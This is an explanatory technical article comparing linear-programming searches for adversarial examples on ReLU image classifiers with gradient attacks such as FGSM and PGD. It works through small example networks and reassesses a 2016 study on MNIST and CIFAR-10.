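# Searching for Adversarial Examples with Linear Programs, Compared with Gradient Attacks

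## Piecewise-linear networks and fast gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that is close to one a neural network classifies correctly, but that the network labels differently. It is usually an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they made almost invisible changes to photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, had recognised correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich.

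Finding an adversarial example means searching the images near a given one, and there are far too many to try them all. Gradient attacks calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error most, then take a step in that direction. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) introduced another method, which uses the fact that many networks consist of linear pieces and searches one piece exactly with a linear program. If either search finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the network is robust or the search missed an adversarial example elsewhere.

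### Budget, margin, distortion and success rate

An image is a vector x of n numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A perturbation is a vector d added to x, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed for d. Unless the text names another norm, size means the largest change to any one pixel (the max norm). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a max-norm budget as limiting how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. Budgets in different norms are not comparable. For example, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in the max norm and 2.8 in Euclidean length.

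For each competing label, the margin is the original label's score minus the competing label's score. All margins are positive while the network keeps its original answer, and the input is adversarial once any margin reaches zero or below.

Minimum distortion is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. It is hard to compute for a real network, and most methods only bound it. Finding an adversarial example at distance 0.08 proves that the minimum distortion is at most 0.08. A failed search proves no bound unless there is a separate reason to think it was complete. Carlini and Wagner similarly point out that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, which is of little use if the attacks are weak and fail often.

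The success rate at a budget ε is the share of test inputs for which a method finds an adversarial example within ε. It estimates what Bastani and colleagues call the adversarial frequency, the probability that a randomly drawn input has a minimum distortion of ε or less. On a given test set, an attack's success rate cannot exceed the true share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε. Some papers instead report the network's error rate on perturbed images, which also counts images the network misclassified before perturbation.

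### One activation pattern, one linear function

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero: relu(t) = max(0, t). A network with one hidden layer of such units computes

f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and the vectors b₁ and b₂ hold constants. Everything in this formula is linear apart from the ReLU. For a particular input each hidden unit is either on or off, and the record of which are on is the activation pattern. Write the pattern as a diagonal matrix Σ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For every input with that same pattern, relu(W₁x + b₁) equals Σ(W₁x + b₁), and multiplying out gives

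f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₂ΣW₁ and a = W₂Σb₁ + b₂.

The set of inputs that share one activation pattern is called a linear region, though "affine" would be more precise because of the constant a. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, extend the same substitution to any number of layers and point out that V and a take only slightly more computation than the ordinary output. Each region has flat sides because each unit's state imposes one linear inequality on x. The network's output is continuous where two regions meet. The number of regions is finite but grows exponentially with the size of the network.

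Convolutions and average pooling are linear. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so it is linear as long as the same input remains the largest. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The softmax is not linear, but it preserves the order of the scores, so the scores alone determine the predicted label.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that receive h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The score of class A is 1 + 3 relu(h₂) and the score of class B is relu(h₁). At the input (0.2, 0.2), the first unit is on and the second is off. The scores are 1 and 0.6, so the label is A and the margin, A's score minus B's, is 0.4. Throughout this region the margin is 1 − 2x₁ − x₂, so raising either input lowers it. When x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, the second unit switches on and the margin becomes x₁ +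 2x₂ − 0.5, which increases with either input.

### What a linear program can answer

A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Solvers for these problems are mature and fast. When the perturbation budget is finite, the solver either returns an optimum, meaning a best point and its value, or reports that the program is infeasible, meaning that no point satisfies all the constraints.

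Both answers are exact up to rounding error, but only for the constraints in the program. An infeasible program doesn't rule out adversarial examples among the inputs that those constraints exclude.

### The fast gradient sign method is a linear program

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the best-known gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

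x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the training loss, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. One pass of backpropagation computes the gradient ∇ₓJ, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel's value. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε.

To see where the formula comes from, write g for the gradient. Close to x the loss is roughly J + g·d, so the most harmful perturbation within the budget is the solution of this problem:

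maximise g·d subject to −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. No constraint links one coordinate to another, so we can choose each dᵢ separately, without a solver. The term gᵢdᵢ is largest at dᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at dᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. The solution is therefore d = ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

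This program is always feasible, because d = 0 satisfies it, but its solution may not change the label. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) makes this trade-off explicit. It starts with a problem that requires the perturbation to stay within the budget and to make the linearised margin negative. If g now denotes the gradient of the margin, that problem has no solution whenever ε‖g‖₁ is smaller than the margin. In the small network above, the margin is 0.4 and ‖g‖₁ is 3, so it is infeasible for any budget below about 0.133. Minimising the linearised margin within the budget instead gives a step of −ε · sign(g), and maximising the linearised training loss within the budget gives FGSM.

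For a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM step is the worst perturbation of its max-norm size. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for logistic regression. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s has an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) shows that FGSM is optimal for linear models under the max norm, so attacks with many steps cannot improve on it. With more than two classes, even inside one linear region, the gradient of the usual loss is a weighted mixture of the gradients of all the margins, and its sign may not be the best direction against any single competing class.

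The larger difficulty in a ReLU network is that g describes only the region around x, and the step can leave that region. In the small network, FGSM follows the gradient and raises both inputs. With a budget of 0.3 it reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the linear formula predicts a margin of −0.5, but the true margin is 1.0 because the second unit has switched on along the way. FGSM fails with any other budget too, since the margin along this diagonal never falls below 0.25. Yet the point (0.5, 0) is within the same budget of 0.3, and it counts as adversarial because the two scores are equal there. A single-region search finds this point because, unlike FGSM, it stays where the gradient is valid, in this case by requiring the second unit to stay off.

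Something similar happens on trained networks. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) report that on some datasets FGSM could not make a network misclassify every image, even with a very large ε.

### Many steps, and attacks that minimise distance

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its value in the original x back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. PGD improves on FGSM by recomputing the gradient at every step, so after a step crosses into a new linear region,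 the next step uses that region's gradient.

PGD can still fail. On the small network, steps of 0.1 starting from (0.2, 0.2) lead to (0.3, 0.3), where the gradient has reversed, then back to (0.2, 0.2), and the cycle repeats forever. In practice, people restart PGD from many random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist where such attacks rarely reach, so a PGD run that finds no adversarial example is evidence of robustness but not proof.

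FGSM and PGD increase the loss within a fixed perturbation budget. Three other attacks, used as comparisons in later experiments, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues use the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to minimise the loss for a chosen wrong label plus a constant times the size of the perturbation, and they search over the constant. DeepFool approximates the network linearly at the current point, moves to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty that is zero once the chosen wrong label has the highest score.

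All three are slower than FGSM and usually find adversarial examples closer to the original image. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that perturbations averaged 0.2 times the Euclidean length of the image for DeepFool and 1.0 times for FGSM. They set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM's designers meant it to be fast and never claimed that its perturbations were minimal.

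### The linear explanation of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses had been that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity. Adding ε · sign(w) to the input of a unit with weight vector w raises its activation by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, with an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the activation rises by almost 2.

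Designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, so the same arithmetic ought to work on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this prediction with FGSM. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so this network is also piecewise linear.) A plain linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%. The budget seems large for an attack that is supposed to be imperceptible, but they defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

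These figures are good evidence that the gradient at the original image points in a damaging direction, but weaker evidence about where adversarial examples lie, because a step that changes hundreds of pixels by 0.25 each may cross many region boundaries. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction for one image, the curves visibly consisted of several straight segments. Balda and colleagues note that later work has challenged the explanation itself.

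Using FGSM to evaluate a network trained to resist it is also a problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on both clean and FGSM examples, and its error rate on new FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bastani and colleagues object that such a result does not show whether a more precise attack would still succeed. Their own search nevertheless starts from the linear explanation. They reasoned that if linearity produces adversarial examples, they should search the region around the input where the network is exactly linear.

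## The linear program for one linear region, worked on three small networks

A linear program can search the region around an input only if the distance, the region's boundaries and the change of label can all be written as linear inequalities, as they can for a ReLU network.

### Writing out the program

Let x be the original input, z the input to find, and k the target label, meaning the wrong label that z should get. The single-region LP minimises t subject to:

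1. −t ≤ zᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate i
2. sⱼ(vⱼ·z + aⱼ) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit j
3. fₖ(z) ≥ fₗ(z) for every other label l

The unknowns are t and the coordinates of z. Line 1 keeps every coordinate change within t, so the smallest possible t is the max-norm distance from x to z.

Line 2 describes the region. As long as the ReLUs in earlier layers keep their states, hidden unit j receives a linear function of the input, vⱼ·z + aⱼ. The factor sⱼ is +1 if the unit is on at x and −1 if it is off, so the inequality, called a sign constraint, keeps the unit in the same state. Line 3 requires the target label to have the highest score, and it is linear because the scores are linear inside the region.

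*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) gives the constraints for other layer types. A max-pooling unit needs one inequality for each input that was not the largest at x. Layers that are linear everywhere, including skip connections and batch normalisation at test time, add no constraints.

They also give two versions of line 3, the targeted one above and an untargeted one. The untargeted version only requires label k to score at least as high as the original label, and takes the smallest t over all choices of k. For a single k, the targeted version is stricter. It rejects a point where k scores higher than the original label but a third label scores higher than both, even though that point is adversarial.

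The program grows in proportion to the network. Croce and Hein tested networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. For a 784-pixel image and ten labels, the program has 785 unknowns and 6,697 inequalities, of which 5,120 are sign constraints. Many of the sign constraints have no effect. Bastani and colleagues give an example with eight hidden units, where six of the eight sign constraints hold throughout the region and only two restrict it. On real networks, they save time by adding a constraint only when a trial solution violates it.

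Bastani and colleagues derive the same program differently. An exact description of a ReLU has two alternatives, one for when the unit is off and one for when it is on. They run the network on x and, for every ReLU, keep only the alternative that holds there. This can remove inputs from the search but cannot add any, so every solution is a real adversarial example, up to rounding error, and its distance from x is at least the minimum distortion.

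The same constraints work with other norms. Minimising the sum of the absolute coordinate changes also gives a linear program, while minimising Euclidean length gives a quadratic program.

### The answer without the sign constraints

For a single competing label, dropping the sign constraints leaves a problem that needs no solver. Let m be the margin at x and g its gradient. The task is to find the smallest perturbation d with m + g·d ≤ 0. As in the derivation of FGSM, the best perturbation of size t is −t · sign(g), which lowers the linearised margin by t‖g‖₁. The smallest sufficient t is therefore

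t = m / ‖g‖₁,

the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

Huang, Xu and colleagues published this formula and versions for other norms in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), the year before the LP search appeared. They compute it for every wrong label and take the smallest result. Their answer is approximate because they apply the formula to the softmax probabilities, which are nonlinear even inside one region. The formula is exact when applied to the scores, if the point it gives lies in the starting region.

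Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turn that proviso into a test. By the same formula, the distance to the region's wall for hidden unit j is |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖₁. The test compares d_B, the distance to the nearest wall, with d_D, the smallest value of m / ‖g‖₁ over the wrong labels. If d_D is at most d_B, all inputs closer than d_D lie inside the region, and d_D is the minimum distortion of the whole network. Otherwise, the test proves only that the minimum distortion is at least d_B. The sign constraints can then change the answer, as they do in two of the three networks below.

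### Three networks with one switching unit each

Each network has two labels and inputs that can take any real value. The search starts at the origin, where the margin is 1. A ReLU network can include a linear term by using a unit with a large bias, because relu(x + 10) − 10 equals x for every x above −10. These units are always on in the examples, so their sign constraints never matter, and each margin has just one unit that can switch.

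| Network | Margin | Single-region LP | Without the sign constraint | Minimum distortion | FGSM succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.5x − 2 relu(x − 0.5) | infeasible | 2 | 0.8 | ε ≥ 0.8 |
| B | 1 − 2x + 4 relu(x − 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ ε ≤ 0.7 |
| C | 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 4 relu(x₁ − 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.4 | never |

With two labels, the loss rises as the margin falls, so FGSM moves each input by ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

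### Network A: the nearest adversarial example is in the next region

At the origin, the switching unit's input is −0.5, so the unit is off and the sign constraint is x ≤ 0.5. Inside this region the margin is 1 − 0.5x, which is zero or negative only when x ≥ 2. No x satisfies both constraints, so the LP is infeasible for any budget.

Once x passes 0.5, the unit switches on and the margin becomes 2 − 2.5x. The margin now falls five times as fast as before and reaches zero at x = 0.8. For negative x the margin is above 1, so the minimum distortion is 0.8. FGSM with ε = 1 moves the input to x = 1, where the margin is −0.5.

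FGSM succeeds here even though its linear approximation is wrong. Extrapolating from the gradient at the origin gives a margin of 0.5 at x = 1, which would not be adversarial. But the gradient gives the right direction, and the margin falls faster than predicted outside the linear region. Dropping the sign constraint from the LP also gives an adversarial example, at x = 2, but this is 2.5 times as far away as the nearest one.

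The linear program is always feasible, like the one behind FGSM, if its objective is instead to minimise the margin inside the region without requiring it to reach zero. For network A with a budget of 1, the solution is x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.75. This point is not adversarial, but it lies on the region's boundary, and the nearest adversarial example is on the other side of that boundary.

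### Network B: FGSM steps over the adversarial examples

In network B the unit is off up to x = 0.6. The margin in that region is 1 − 2x, so the LP returns x = 0.5. This is the minimum distortion because the region's nearest boundary is farther away, at 0.6.

Beyond the wall the margin is 2x − 1.4, which becomes positive again above x = 0.7, so the adversarial examples fill only the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. FGSM with ε = 1 lands at x = 1, where the margin is 0.6, and fails. A smaller step would have worked, so an FGSM failure at one budget doesn't rule out adversarial examples well inside that budget. Trying several step sizes in the same direction is a remedy that takes little compute.

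PGD with a budget of 1 and steps of 0.1 reaches x = 0.5 on its fifth step and then stays between 0.5 and 0.7. With steps of 0.4, it alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.8, where the margin is 0.2. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that step size can strongly affect PGD's success rate. As a starting point, they usually cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. In network B, one such cut, from 0.4 to 0.04, lets PGD reach an adversarial example from either point.

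Trained networks can behave like network B, particularly after training on FGSM examples. Such training can end in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists FGSM but no longer resists attacks with several steps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots the decision boundary around one input before and after this happens. At epoch 10, a large step along the FGSM direction changes the label and a small one does not, as in network A. By epoch 15, the small step is more effective. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls the same pattern decision boundary distortion, in which the network seems robust at the largest allowed perturbation but fails at smaller ones. This is probably because FGSM training uses only the end of each full-size step, so it does not penalize mistakes at smaller steps.

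### Network C: FGSM fails at every step size

Network C has two inputs, and the sign constraint is x₁ ≤ 0.3. Inside the region the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Raising x₁ lowers the margin twice as fast as raising x₂, but x₁ cannot exceed 0.3. Setting x₁ = 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.7 − 0.5x₂, which reaches zero at x₂ = 1.4. The LP returns (0.3, 1.4), at a distance of 1.4.

No adversarial example is closer. Past the wall the margin is −0.2 + 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, so it grows as x₁ increases, and x₂ would have to exceed 1.4 for it to turn negative. The LP alone cannot establish that no example is closer, because it covers only the region before the wall. The test with d_B and d_D proves only that the minimum distortion is at least 0.3, since the nearest wall is at 0.3 and d_D is 0.67.

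FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it raises both inputs by the same amount. Along that diagonal, the margin falls from 1 to 0.55 at (0.3, 0.3) and then rises, so no step size changes the classification. To find an adversarial example, FGSM would have to move x₂ much farther than x₁.

Without the sign constraint, the LP would give a distance of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 and the point (0.67, 0.67). The true margin there is about 1.47, which is higher than at the origin. This error is worse than the one in network A, where the formula overestimated the distance but still gave an adversarial example. Here, no adversarial example exists at the distance the LP would give.

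PGD can find an adversarial example for network C because it recomputes the gradient at each step. With a budget of 1.5 and steps of 0.1, both inputs rise until x₁ reaches the wall. After that, x₁ moves back and forth around 0.3 while x₂ keeps rising. On the fifteenth step PGD reaches (0.3, 1.5), where the margin is −0.05.

That success depends on the step size. When x₂ is 1.5, the input is adversarial only if x₁ is between 0.25 and about 0.32. With steps of 0.2, x₁ alternates between 0.2 and 0.4, both outside that interval, so PGD never succeeds within this budget. The LP has no step size and places x₁ exactly on the wall.

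*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar problem in trained networks. When single-step adversarial training fails, the loss surface bends sharply near the data points, and the linear approximation behind FGSM becomes unreliable. In a ReLU network, the margin can bend only at the boundaries between linear regions.

### Why the search can return nothing

If the LP for one region includes the budget as the constraint t ≤ ε, it can be infeasible for four reasons, each of which rules out something different.

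The decision boundary may miss the region altogether, as in network A. This rules out the target label everywhere in the region, at any distance. If it happens for every wrong label, the region contains no adversarial examples, but the next region may still contain one. Croce and Hein acknowledge that a region can contain none, but say that at least one label typically gives an adversarial example. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks to the number of relevant regions and how their pieces of decision boundary fit together, because the problem inside each region is simple.

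Some walls stop the search unnecessarily. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) and *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) both note that the network may follow the same linear function on both sides of a wall. For example, a unit may feed only into later units that stay off, so switching it doesn't change the output. The sign constraint still stops the search at that wall, even if an adversarial example lies just beyond it and the search could have found it with the same linear function.

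A region may also contain adversarial examples, but only beyond the budget. An infeasible result then rules out the target label only in the part of the region within ε. In network C, no region has an adversarial example within a budget of 1. But the same result can be misleading when another region has an example within the budget. This happens if network A is given a second input, so that the margin is 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2 relu(x₁ − 0.5). The nearest example in the starting region is (0.5, 1.5), so the LP is infeasible at a budget of 1. The next region has an example at a distance of only 0.67, and FGSM with ε = 1 succeeds.

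If the budget is no larger than the distance to the nearest wall, the starting region contains every allowed input. Finding no adversarial example for any wrong label then proves that the network is robust at that budget. In network C, this argument applies to budgets up to 0.3.

The LP can also miss an adversarial example by targeting the wrong label. For speed, Bastani and colleagues try only the label with the second-highest score. Suppose a purely linear network with one input x labels a digit as 4, with 9 in second place and 7 in third. The margin against 9 is 0.2 − 0.1x and the margin against 7 is 1 + 2x. Starting from x = 0, the input must move by 2 to reach label 9 but only by 0.5 to reach label 7. With a budget of 1, the LP for label 9 is therefore infeasible. FGSM on the usual cross-entropy loss steps to x = −1, where the network outputs 7. It moves in that direction because the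 margin against 7 changes so much faster that it determines the sign of the gradient.

An infeasible LP for label 9 therefore rules out only 9, and only in that region. Checking every wrong label in the region takes one LP per label, so ten digits require nine programs instead of one. The formula m / ‖g‖₁ can reduce that number. It ignores some of the constraints, so its value never exceeds the LP's answer for the same label, and the search can skip any label for which this value is larger than ε.

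Gradient attacks can also fail by choosing a poor target label. In the digit example, PGD that always targets the current runner-up starts by targeting 9, moves to x = 1 and fails. Gowal and colleagues measured this effect on a million random linear classifiers with three labels. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate was 92.39% when only one incorrect label was within reach. Attacking each incorrect label separately succeeded every time. They prove that this always works for linear classifiers when the set of allowed inputs is convex, but the guarantee doesn't extend to networks with many regions.

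Finally, limits on the input values may exclude the adversarial example. A pixel must stay between 0 and 1, which adds two inequalities per pixel to the LP. Take a linear network with margin 1 − x₁ + x₂ and two pixels that both start at 0. Without the limits, the nearest adversarial example is (0.5, −0.5), at a distance of 0.5. That point is not a valid image because x₂ is negative. With the limits, x₂ cannot decrease, so x₁ must rise to 1 and the distance becomes 1. At a budget of 0.6, the LP is infeasible only because of the limits. The result still rules out every valid image in the region within the budget, which is enough if an attacker can submit only images. It does not cover inputs outside the pixel range or images in other regions.

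The gradient attack DeepFool ignores these limits when it calculates a step and then clips the result back into range, which can leave it short of the decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, instead find the nearest point on the linearised boundary that respects the limits, in about the time it takes to sort the pixels. If there is no such point, their attack moves towards the corner of the allowed box closest to the boundary and computes a new gradient from there, a step that has no equivalent in a single-region LP.

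One can tell the four causes apart by solving the program for every wrong label without the budget or the pixel limits, then adding these constraints back one at a time. If the program is infeasible for every wrong label even without them, the decision boundary does not pass through the region.

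## The 2016 study on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that introduced the method

Bastani and colleagues designed the single-region LP mainly to measure robustness. They distrusted tests that attack a network with the same algorithm that generated its adversarial training examples, so they wanted a measure that would work for any network, regardless of how it was trained.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

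The study uses two measures. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within ε, and adversarial severity is the average minimum distortion for those inputs alone. A lower severity is worse because the adversarial examples are closer to the original images.

Suppose that four of ten test images have minimum distortions of 4, 10, 16 and 18 grey levels, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, and the other six are above 20. At a budget of 20, the frequency is 40% and the severity is 12. If retraining raises the distortions of 16 and 18 above 20, the frequency falls to 20%. The severity falls to 7, which looks worse even though no image has become easier to attack.

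A referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the study, pointed out this problem and suggested averaging over all images, counting those beyond the budget as zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the example that average falls from 4.8 to 1.4. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important number and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists both measures.

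The study uses the LP's answer as its estimate of each minimum distortion. This answer is never smaller than the true minimum, so the estimated frequency can be too low but not too high. The estimated severity can be wrong in either direction, because the search overestimates some distances and leaves some images out of the average.

### From two alternatives per unit to one

The exact problem has a variable for every unit's output, and linear equations connect the layers. A ReLU with input u and output v must satisfy one of two alternatives:

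(u ≤ 0 and v = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and v = u).

The "or" in each ReLU's constraints makes the problem hard, because N ReLUs allow up to 2ᴺ combinations of alternatives, and each combination is a separate linear program.

The single-region LP is the program for the original input's combination. Bastani and colleagues call this choice a convex restriction, because the remaining points form a convex subset of the original set. A convex relaxation does the opposite and enlarges the set. Another NIPS referee asked whether the combination could be chosen at random instead, which would let the search try other regions.

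The formula Bastani and colleagues print for this step pairs u ≤ 0 with v = u, and u > 0 with v = 0, which is the wrong way round. As written, it would make each unit pass on negative inputs and block positive ones, so the program would describe a different network. If the solver also enforced the correct disjunction, every ReLU would need an input of exactly zero. The paper states the disjunction correctly, and it correctly says to keep whichever alternative the input satisfies, so this is almost certainly a misprint. A NIPS referee had suspected that the conditions were switched, but the proceedings version still has the same equations.

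Solving the full program took Bastani and colleagues more than two minutes per image on their MNIST network. They reduced this to about 1.5 seconds by starting with the equations alone and adding inequalities only when a trial solution violated them. Once a solution violates no inequalities, it is also optimal for the full program, because adding constraints can never shorten the distance. If a partial program is infeasible, the full program is too. On their poster, they call this loop "abstraction-refinement".

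Even when the only target is the label with the second-highest score, the search takes 1.5 seconds per image, so a single process working through the 60,000 MNIST training images one at a time would need about 25 hours per pass.

### Results within 20 grey levels

The MNIST network was LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits, with ReLUs in place of its original sigmoid units. The CIFAR-10 network was network-in-network (NiN), a 23-layer convolutional network. The budget for both was 20 grey levels, or about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

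On LeNet, the LP found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the 10,000 test images, at an average distance of 12.4 grey levels. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32%, at an average distance of 11.9, and took about as long per image as the LP. FGSM found one adversarial example in the test set and four among the 60,000 training images.

The LP therefore returned nothing within the budget for about 9,285 test images, or 93%. Some of these images may still have adversarial examples within the budget, either in a region the LP did not search or with a label it did not target. The true adversarial frequency is therefore at least 7.15%, but the LP gives no upper limit. The 7.15% may also include up to 92 images that LeNet already misclassified, given its error rate of 0.92%, because Bastani and colleagues compare the new label with the network's own label, not the correct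 one.

NiN was much easier to attack. The LP found adversarial examples for 61.5% of its test images, at an average distance of only 2.82 grey levels. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor.

DeepFool's results on NiN can be used to estimate how many adversarial examples the LP missed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool on their own copy of the network and found that the average perturbation in the max norm was 0.008 of the image's largest pixel value. The average would have been higher if more than about a tenth of the images had needed a perturbation above 0.078, the budget that Bastani and colleagues used. So at least about 90% of the images had an adversarial example within that budget, while the LP found one for 61.5%. The comparison is rough because the two copies have different test errors, 11.5% and 8.7%, and the calculation assumes that DeepFool worked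 on raw pixel values. Still, it suggests that many of the NiN images for which the LP found nothing did have an adversarial example within the budget.

The same calculation says nothing about LeNet, where DeepFool's average was 0.10, already above the budget.

### Rounding, score gaps and the L-BFGS baseline

The LP's solution usually lies exactly on the decision boundary, where two labels have the same score. MNIST pixel values are whole numbers, so saving the solution as an image requires rounding, which can restore the original label. For example, if the LP changes every pixel by 12.4 grey levels, rounding reduces each change to 12, which may be too small to change the label.

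Bastani and colleagues avoided this when generating examples for training by requiring the target label's score to exceed every other score by at least 3.0. They required a gap of only 0.15 for L-BFGS, because it found far fewer examples with a larger one. With the 0.15 gap, rounding still spoiled 8.3% of the examples on the MNIST training set.

A larger gap makes the task harder. Within one region, ignoring its walls, a required gap of α raises the distance from m / ‖g‖₁ to (m + α) / ‖g‖₁. For an image with a margin of 6, a gap of 3.0 makes the perturbation 50% larger, while a gap of 0.15 makes it 2.5% larger.

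It isn't clear which gaps were used for the test-set counts. The paper introduces the gap of 3.0 for fine-tuning and doesn't say whether it also applied to the 7.15% measurement. If it did, the LP had the harder task, and the results underestimate its lead over L-BFGS. If the LP had no gap and L-BFGS kept its 0.15, L-BFGS was at a disadvantage, but probably not one large enough to explain a fivefold difference.

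The choice of norm could matter more. Bastani and colleagues describe the L-BFGS attack as penalising the max norm of the perturbation, whereas *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as minimising Euclidean length. Bastani and colleagues ran a program by Tabacof and Valle, whose paper *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) gives the formula without specifying a norm. The program doubles the weight on the classification loss until the label changes, then searches for the smallest weight that changes it. Each attempt runs L-BFGS for at most 150 iterations.

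If this program minimised Euclidean length, measuring its success in the max norm was an unfair test. For example, a linear network with five inputs might have a margin of 120 and a margin gradient with entries of size 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest max-norm perturbation that reaches the decision boundary would move every input by 120 / 8 = 15 grey levels. The smallest Euclidean perturbation that reaches it would move the first input by 24 and the others by 6. At a max-norm budget of 20, only the max-norm perturbation would count as a success.

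L-BFGS performs reasonably well when judged by Euclidean length. On LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations averaged 0.25 times the length of the image, compared with 0.20 for DeepFool. On NiN, the averages were 0.024 for L-BFGS and 0.023 for DeepFool.

One expert referee for NIPS complained that the study did not check that the L-BFGS baseline reproduced earlier results, and that it had no baseline at all on CIFAR-10. The LP found hundreds of adversarial examples that this version of L-BFGS missed, but it is uncertain how much of that lead comes from the method and how much from the norm or the settings.

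### One FGSM success in 10,000 images

The FGSM result is harder to accept. Bastani and colleagues moved each pixel by 20 grey levels along the sign of the gradient and found almost no adversarial examples, so they left FGSM out of their table. They add that FGSM couldn't measure severity anyway, because every example it finds is exactly 20 grey levels from the original image. They do not explain why FGSM failed so often.

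FGSM is at a disadvantage partly because its step is fixed. The LP and L-BFGS look for the smallest perturbation that works, while FGSM tests a single point and can miss adversarial examples closer to the image, as it does in network B. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) describes FGSM's gradient as the direction for a line search, which tries different distances along it. A line search might have found more examples on LeNet, but FGSM with a fixed step works far better on other MNIST networks than it did on LeNet.

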